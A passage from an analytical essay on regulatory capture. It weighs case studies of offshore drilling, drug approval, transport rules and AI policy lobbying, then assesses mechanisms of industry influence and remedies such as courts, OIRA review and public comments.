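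Carrigan separates the misconduct from the drilling policy. In *Reform in Real Time*, a later chapter on the agency's break-up, he describes a scandal in an office of roughly 50 people that collected royalties from companies in oil and gas instead of cash. Investigators accused 19 employees. Nine had taken gifts, and two of those had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The office belonged to the revenue division, based in Colorado, far from the staff who oversaw rigs in the Gulf. This clears the safety staff of that scandal, but Carpenter and Moss also cite a press report of fraternising and drugs at an MMS office in Louisiana.

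Carrigan argues mainly that the public and its representatives wanted more drilling. He uses Gallup polls and a count of the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified.

| Measure | Earlier | Before the spill |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth or environment? | Environment ahead almost four to one (April 1990) | Growth ahead by 15 points (early 2010) |
| Energy production or environment? | Environment ahead by 16 points (March 2001) | Energy ahead by 7 points (March 2010) |
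| Hearings that dealt with regulation | 22 (1982–1995) | 1 (1996–2009) |
| Hearings that dealt with the environment | 41 (1982–1995) | 13 (1996–2009) |

Congress also passed laws to encourage offshore drilling. In 1995 it waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, and in 2006 it told the agency to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year. Nearly 70 per cent of that area had been closed to drilling. Presidents Bush and Obama both announced expansions of drilling. Even the agency's cooperative approach had supporters outside the industry. The Clinton administration encouraged it, and in 1993 an advisory group that included coastal states and environmental organisations recommended running offshore operations by consensus.

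Under the first part of the test, if the public interest is whatever voters and their representatives repeatedly choose, the agency was serving it by promoting drilling, and this was not capture just because oil companies wanted the same thing. Moss and Carpenter accept that special interests did influence the agency, so Carrigan has reduced the role of capture without eliminating it.

The argument works less well for safety. People in the polls chose between broad priorities, and the statutes required the agency to lease more sea floor. Neither called for the agency to accept weak protection against blowouts. A critic could propose a narrower model, in which the agency should allow as much drilling as Congress wants but require precautions that are worth their cost, and then ask whether industry weakened those precautions.

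The rule on safety-management plans would be a good place to look for evidence of capture. The agency and the petroleum institute had worked together on such plans since the early 1990s, and Carrigan reports that the agency began preliminary work on a regulation in 2006. It made the plans compulsory only after the spill. Industry pressure could explain the delay, but so could low political interest, since Congress held one relevant hearing in 14 years. Officials may have copied the institute's language because they deferred to it or because its engineers knew most about deep wells. The gifts in Colorado cannot distinguish between these explanations, but drafts and correspondence from 2006 to 2010 might.

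### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Carpenter writes that such a gatekeeper is a plausible candidate for capture, because large firms could use it to limit entry and protect their own access to the market. Researchers can test this version of the entry-barrier theory. If it were true, established firms should have wanted the FDA to have this power, and the agency should favour their applications.

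In his chapter of "Preventing Regulatory Capture", Carpenter finds little sign of capture at the Food and Drug Administration. Industry groups opposed the reforms that led to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Carpenter also analysed how long the agency took to review new drugs, including whether an applicant's size or nationality made a difference, and found no good statistical evidence that it was protecting established companies.

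Carpenter takes corrosive capture more seriously. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. In Wallach's account, Carpenter is sympathetic to the view that the agency's reliance on this money let the industry's political organisations "shape the conversation about how drugs ought to be regulated", leading to hurried, lax reviews and a culture that favoured deregulation.

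Unlike many allegations of capture, this account identifies an actor and a plausible route of influence. Causation is difficult to establish, however, because AIDS activists had also campaigned for faster approval and the political climate of the 1980s and 1990s was hostile to regulation in general. It is also unclear whether faster approval serves the public interest, since it helps patients who would otherwise go without a drug but harms those who take one whose dangers a longer review would have revealed. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so faster decisions were not necessarily more careless.

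### Rules on transport

Yackee (2013), in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, defines capture differently, as control of an agency's policy decisions by a subset of people or organisations outside it. Influence is necessary for control but not sufficient, so she uses a two-part test. As Wallach describes it, a group must take part in rulemaking persistently and out of proportion to others, and it must consistently influence the result. The case for capture is stronger if the group's aims conflict with what other political actors want.

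Yackee looked for capture in a sample of Department of Transportation rules from 2002 to 2005. She analysed the content of the rules and the comments on them, and surveyed commenters by telephone about who had influence. She covered both the period before the department published a proposal and the formal comments afterwards. The earlier period matters because a group that shapes the first draft may have little left to ask for later.

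Wallach says Yackee is confident she found capture, but objects that her data would look the same if business had simply won the argument. Suppose lorry manufacturers tell the department that a proposed brake fails in freezing weather, and officials drop it. The manufacturers have taken part and got their way, and the roads are safer. If they were right about ten rules in a row, a researcher using Yackee's test could mistake their expertise for control. To tell the difference, the researcher would have to examine the arguments and ask whether officials would have accepted them from someone else.

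Wallach also complains that Yackee never says what public interest the department was supposed to serve. Her evidence therefore cannot show a shift away from the public interest, but it can support part of the editors' third requirement, that industry acted effectively.

Carpenter and Moss interpret her chapter quite differently. They list it among the studies suggesting that scholars have over-diagnosed capture, and they describe capture of the department as far from complete, partly because state officials also comment on its rules and can offset business influence. Wallach and the editors may both describe her results fairly, since business could have had a great deal of influence without complete control. But neither description shows that the department was captured in the editors' sense.

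### Accusations over AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, also uses a looser definition than the editors do. It requires that industry influence produced an outcome against the public interest, but it does not require intent. A company that sincerely gave bad advice could therefore meet the definition. The paper draws on interviews with 17 experts in January and February 2024, before the state AI laws of 2025 and 2026. Most of the experts feared weak rules, but most did not think that industry had yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how much people can disagree about the first part of the editors' test.

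Birhane and co-authors (2026) searched 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture. This is evidence that companies act to influence policy, but journalists can only report the attempts they discover, and some attempts fail. Birhane and co-authors say they do not measure the extent of capture.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He blamed the company for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

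To meet the editors' standard, Sacks would first have to say what AI law should achieve, perhaps a lower risk of serious accidents at a cost that small developers can bear. He would then have to show that a particular law departed from that goal in Anthropic's favour. The revenue exemption counts against that claim, though a critic could argue that growing companies will eventually lose it. Finally, he would need evidence that Anthropic knowingly pushed the law away from the public interest and had an appreciable effect on it. Anthropic's public support for the law shows that it acted, but a developer might have supported the law out of fear of either accidents or competitors. Comparing successive drafts of the bill with what Anthropic asked for, and when, would be more informative. Amodei's point about customers concerns motive, which cannot settle the question for either side.

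### How rare is strong capture?

The case studies give only limited support to Moss and Carpenter's suspicion that strong capture is rare. They show that several well-known accusations of capture went further than the evidence. But they are a poor guide to how common capture is, because the agencies are not a random sample. Most drew attention through a scandal, a disaster or an existing academic dispute, and an industry that quietly controlled an obscure licensing board might go unnoticed.

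Because the standard of proof is high, the three-part test could miss many cases of strong capture. Nobody knows its real detection rate. If it detected only one case in ten, researchers who applied it to four strongly captured agencies would still have about a 66 per cent chance of finding no strong capture (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If it detected half of all cases, that chance would fall to about 6 per cent.

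This problem affects the radio study less, because Moss and Decker found direct evidence for another explanation. In the studies of mines, oil and drugs, industry influence remains part of the explanation, but its size is uncertain. Whether that influence amounts to strong capture also depends on how much value the regulation still has for the public, and evidence about who influenced an agency cannot show that.

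## How industry influence works and how to limit it

Where capture is weak, the remedy is to reform the regulation rather than remove it. Reformers first need to know how the industry influences officials. It may bargain with them or threaten them, it may have information they need, or it may have led them to share its outlook. Each of these can produce the same industry-friendly rule, but a remedy for one can make another worse.

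### Bargains and threats

In the oldest account of capture, officials trade favourable decisions for something they want. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) lists several forms this can take besides bribery. Agencies may depend on firms for funds, legislators may take a firm's support and then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. A firm can also threaten an official who will not bargain, for instance with a lawsuit.

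The game theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that dividing oversight of an industry among several regulators makes secret bargains harder. A single agency that knows how much a factory pollutes can conceal the figures in return for a favour. If one agency measures what the factory releases into the air and another measures what it releases into the river, neither can hide the total, and the factory needs two secret deals instead of one. Each regulator also knows less, so it has less discretion to trade for favours. But two small agencies may be easier to frighten with threats than one large one.

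Before the financial crisis, four main federal regulators shared oversight of American banking, but dividing oversight did not keep them strict. Kwak writes that the Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to attract fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation. Laffont and Martimort's argument for dividing oversight works when a firm has to satisfy every regulator. Banks could instead choose among regulators, a practice called regulatory arbitrage, which gave the regulators a reason to compete by being lenient.

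### Dependence on industry knowledge

An agency may want only to serve the public and still end up favouring industry. The political scientist McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, begins with the debate over financial reform after 2007. Some people wanted to break up the large banks, others wanted to leave the markets alone, and a middle group wanted stronger regulators. The middle group largely won in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. McCarty built a mathematical model of what such regulators can achieve when an industry is hard to understand. It works roughly as follows:

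1. The firm knows what its activities cost society. The agency does not, and has to spend money to find out. The more complex the subject, the more it has to spend.
2. If learning costs too much, the agency relies on information from the firm. The firm uses this advantage to get a policy closer to the one it wants, a gain called an "expertise rent".
3. The legislature takes this into account when it decides what kind of agency it wants. An agency can learn more from a firm whose aims are close to its own, so even a legislature that cares only about the public may prefer an agency sympathetic to industry.

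To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a well-informed rule is worth 60 to the public and a rule written with the firm's help is worth 40, while a ban and no regulation are each worth 0.

| How the agency learns | Value of the rule | Cost of learning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the firm | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Studies the subject without experts | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Studies the subject with its own experts | 60 | 15 | 45 |
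| Two agencies, each with its own experts | 60 | 30 | 30 |

An agency without experts should rely on the firm it regulates, although this produces a worse rule. An agency with its own experts would do better without the firm. But if the legislature splits that agency in two to prevent secret bargains, and each half has to study the subject separately, relying on the firm is again the better choice. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on McCarty's chapter, also warn that splitting a poorly informed agency may reduce its capacity and make it more dependent on industry insiders. A critic who sees only an industry-friendly rule cannot tell whether the agency is corrupt or poorly informed, and a remedy for corruption could leave a poorly informed agency knowing even less.

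In McCarty's later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. Outcomes again move toward the firm's wishes as the subject becomes more complex. If their aims differ, the firm also puts less effort into self-regulation because it fears the agency will exploit what that effort reveals. Appointing tougher officials could therefore reduce what the agency learns.

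Wallach doubts two assumptions behind the results in McCarty's chapter: that an agency can get accurate knowledge if it spends enough, and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second is especially doubtful in finance, where some banks lost heavily on their own mortgage securities. If the firm doesn't understand these costs either, an agency that defers to it gets a biased rule without the knowledge that was supposed to make up for the bias.

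McCarty proposes making the training and careers of specialist staff less dependent on the regulated industry. In an article for ProMarket, Mark Calabria, then at the Cato Institute, proposed simpler rules because officials depend most on industry when an issue is complex. The two proposals can work together, but a simple rule for a complicated business may be easy to evade, and officials need expertise to notice evasion.

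The law professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar offers some evidence that in-house expertise helps agencies resist industry influence. He compared the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with the federal firearms bureau, which has been much less independent of gun dealers. He found that the health agencies had built up their own scientific competence, which earned them a reputation, and that they had allies outside the industry. His comparison cannot establish that expertise made them more independent, because an agency that already has political support may find it easier to hire scientists.

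One success Cuéllar describes is the Food and Drug Administration's attempt in the 1990s to regulate tobacco under its existing drug law. Wallach objects that people had good reasons to oppose it besides sympathy for cigarette companies. The law requires drugs to be safe, so applying it consistently would seemingly have forced tobacco off the market and perhaps created a black market. Every former chief counsel of the agency opposed the move. An agency's scientific standing can help it defeat an industry, but it does not show that the agency has the legal authority to act or that its policy is wise.

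### Cultural capture

Kwak's chapter is about officials who have come to see matters as the industry does, without being corrupt or ignorant. He opens with a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC and ruled for the bank. Kwak concedes that the OCC may simply have been interpreting the law, and that freeing banks from fifty states' limits on fees could make credit cheaper. He asks why financial regulators so often accepted the industry's arguments when both sides had plausible ones.

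Kwak proposes three channels of influence, beginning with group identity. People trust those they see as members of their own group, even when the group was formed by chance. In one experiment, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own randomly formed platoon more than others. Kwak thinks bank regulators often identified with bankers, partly because so many people moved between the two jobs. In 2010 a regulator told an executive at a large financial institution, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the regulator for a member of the new consumer protection bureau.

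Status also affects whose views people adopt. Experimenters chose some players more or less at random and told them they were "stars" because of a trivia quiz. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Finance had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel laureates. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model might still have been impressed by the economists who endorsed it.

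The third channel is relationships, which influence regulators because people dislike disappointing those they will meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind her, who could watch her work, unless they seldom shared shifts. Industry has more opportunities than other groups to form such ties with regulators. In early 2011 the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which was then writing new rules for derivatives, said that probably more than 90 per cent of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

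The experiments are good evidence that these forces exist, but none measured a regulator's decision. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a policy. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of writing the paper was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". The forces are also permanent features of human life, so they cannot alone explain why regulators became more lenient before the crisis. Kwak suggests that they had more effect as finance became harder to understand, lobbying grew and the gap between bankers' and officials' pay widened.

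Cultural capture fits awkwardly with the editors' definition, which requires industry to knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. A bank that deliberately courted its examiners so that they would adopt its views could meet that requirement, but bankers and examiners whose children happen to attend the same school would not. Kwak acknowledges that much of what he describes may fall short of capture in the book's sense. He calls it capture because the results can be the same, but "cultural influence" would be more accurate if intent is missing.

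Wallach complains that charges of capture let people avoid argument. This applies especially to cultural capture, because anyone who favours looser rules can be accused of having "fallen prey to cultural capture". The risk is serious, though the same psychology can bias regulators towards either side. By Kwak's account, people who join the Environmental Protection Agency probably identify with environmental protection, and some critics say that environmental groups have captured it.

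Kwak proposes hiring regulators from more varied backgrounds, consulting boards of academic advisers and appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue the opposing view. The last idea has some experimental support. When researchers asked people playing plaintiffs and defendants to list the weaknesses in their own cases, their bias toward their own side disappeared and they settled more easily. Officials with established careers and reputations may be harder to persuade. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and policy did not change.

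Rules against bribery do little here, because an official who sincerely shares the industry's view isn't acting for personal gain and won't be swayed by a better offer. Kwak also suggests longer bans on former officials lobbying their old agencies, which would weaken personal ties as well as discourage deals. Cutting contact altogether would create the problem McCarty describes, because agencies also get useful information from close relationships with industry.

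### Outside experts

Academic advisers can help only if they are independent of the industry. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in the book that the capture of economists by business interests is widespread. Economists who want board seats or other work in business have reason not to offend companies. Many also need data that only companies can supply. Zingales thinks these pressures subtly bias published research, so an honest agency that follows the literature could end up with the industry's view.

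Wallach finds some of Zingales's argument "rather wild", because Zingales at times treats economists as captured merely for considering what is politically possible. A motive to please companies does not prove that a profession is captured, just as it does not prove that an agency is. But the risk is reason enough for agencies to ask who paid for a study and who controlled its data, and to choose advisers who do not all rely on the same companies.

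### Public comments

Notice and comment lets every group see a proposed rule and object to it before it becomes final. The law professor Steven Croley argued in 2008 that this helps weaker groups most, because without a standard procedure, regulated firms and Congress would be better able than those groups to follow an agency's work. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast had earlier offered a different explanation, that such procedures help legislators keep control of agencies and stop them from selling out to outside groups.

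An agency must consider comments but need not follow them. In 2003, when the OCC proposed its rules on overriding state banking law, it received more than 2,700 letters. The vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules. Kwak reports that the OCC made some changes but kept the central policy.

The procedure may even help industry if firms overwhelm officials with technical material, a practice the law professor Wendy Wagner calls *information capture*. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments about AI sent to ten American federal agencies. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues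 found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. Wagner worries about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its technical material. Trade associations, which often speak for industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. The study does not measure whether any source changed a regulator's mind. It does give good evidence against the fear that businesses fill the text of their own comments with more citations than anyone else.

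It is harder to measure how much comments influence a rule than how often agencies cite them. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court. An agency may therefore discuss an industry's comments at length without giving way to them.

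### Consumer representatives

Members of the public can comment on a rule, but few can follow an agency for years. During the debate over the Dodd-Frank Act, a coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations campaigned for reform, but once agencies began writing the detailed rules, financial firms had far more people to send to meetings. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined a possible remedy in state insurance regulation, *consumer empowerment programmes*. These give consumers a formal representative, which can be a government office or an independent group with an official role.

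Schwarcz's analysis suggests that for such programmes to work, the representatives need a clear and common purpose, expertise, and enough legitimacy for regulators to take them seriously. Without expertise, they can object to an insurer's figures but cannot check them, which is the same disadvantage McCarty's agency faces. Consumers also have conflicting interests. A representative who wins lower premiums for risky drivers may raise them for careful ones, and it is unclear which group the representative should speak for.

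The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull is more optimistic about unofficial groups. He found in case studies that consumers organise more often than capture theory predicts and that their legitimacy gives them influence. If he is right, an official representative may be most useful on obscure subjects that no campaign has taken up.

### Courts

Elizabeth Magill, then dean of Stanford Law School, argues that courts can strike down decisions that industry has distorted. Federal judges have lifetime tenure and are usually harder to influence than regulators. They also require agencies to support their decisions with reasons and evidence, and that support may be weak when a decision was made to please a company. A judge can therefore overturn such a decision without proof of capture.

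Courts act only after an agency has decided, and only if someone with standing (a legal right to bring the case) sues. This favors companies, which can easily show that a strict rule costs them money. People a lenient rule might harm are often scattered and may not know they are at risk. Magill would let more people sue, perhaps including taxpayers and groups with only an ideological interest, and would have courts review more failures to act and patterns of enforcement. These changes would help against corrosive capture, but companies could also use the wider access, and they can afford more lawsuits.

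The Citibank case shows the risk of relying on judges to limit capture. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC even though it acknowledged that the lawsuit seemed to have prompted the agency's rule. In 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ended its general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Judges now have more power to reject an agency's interpretation, whether it favours industry or favours the public over industry's objections.

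### Review by the White House

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews major federal rules before agencies issue them. Law professors Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that OIRA is hard to capture because it deals with many subjects and no single industry dominates its work. It also asks other agencies for their views and requires a standard analysis of costs and benefits, which makes a favour to one industry harder to hide.

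Livermore and Revesz want OIRA to review agencies' inaction too. Otherwise, when an agency drops a rule under industry pressure, OIRA has no proposal to examine. Livermore and Revesz also want agencies to re-examine old rules regularly, so that companies would have to keep defending rules that favour them.

OIRA is independent of the agencies, but it is subject to politics because it is part of the president's staff. If an industry has persuaded the White House, OIRA can pass the industry's wishes on to every agency. This became more important in February 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14215 brought the major rules of independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, under OIRA's review. The order extends the check that Livermore and Revesz favour, but it also lets lobbyists use one office to reach agencies that Congress designed to be independent of the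 president. Cost-benefit analysis is also vulnerable to industry influence, because firms often know the most about what a rule would cost them.

### Press coverage

News reports can make an obscure regulatory question matter to voters. David Moss and Mary Oey studied three cases in which weak groups defeated better-organised ones, and in each, Congress acted after alarming press reports. One was the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste, which passed despite the chemical industry's vehement objections after the contamination at Love Canal became national news. Moss, Alexander Dyck and Zingales found that legislators in the Progressive Era were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after an exposé on the issue they were voting on.

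Timing alone does not separate the effect of the reporting from the effect of the events it described. Press attention also tends to come after harm and then fade, as mine inspectors' behaviour after disasters suggests. If industry quietly weakens a rule, years may pass before the press covers it.

Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, and James Leach, a former Republican congressman, make a similar complaint about Congress in *Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They write that committees usually hold hearings after a disaster and look only at agencies within their own remit. They want regular hearings on capture across the whole government.

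### An inspector general and a capture index

Whitehouse has also proposed an inspector general for regulatory capture. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside government. Wallach mocks the idea of a "roving champion of the public good" and asks what such a person would do. An inspector general could usefully obtain the drafts and correspondence that scholars usually lack. Deciding whether a change to a rule harmed the public would remain a political judgement, and an inspector general who made it could become a target for capture too.

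Carpenter later called Whitehouse's proposal a good start but worried that existing inspectors general are too busy. He also doubted alternatives such as courts, economists and universities. Economists trained in cost-benefit analysis generally cannot measure capture, and universities depend on money from companies and governments. In an essay for ProMarket, he suggested that a president could issue an executive order setting out criteria for capture, which reviewers would combine into an "index". Officials already respond when others review their decisions for fairness or cost, so he thought reviews for capture might make them more alert to industry pressure.

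Carpenter did not say what the index would contain, and the obvious measures are poor. Counting meetings with industry would penalise an agency that was trying to learn about a complex subject. Counting former industry employees would miss officials who had absorbed the industry's views without ever working there. Agencies could also improve their scores by moving conversations off the record. An index might help an investigator decide where to look first, but a high score would only be grounds for suspicion.
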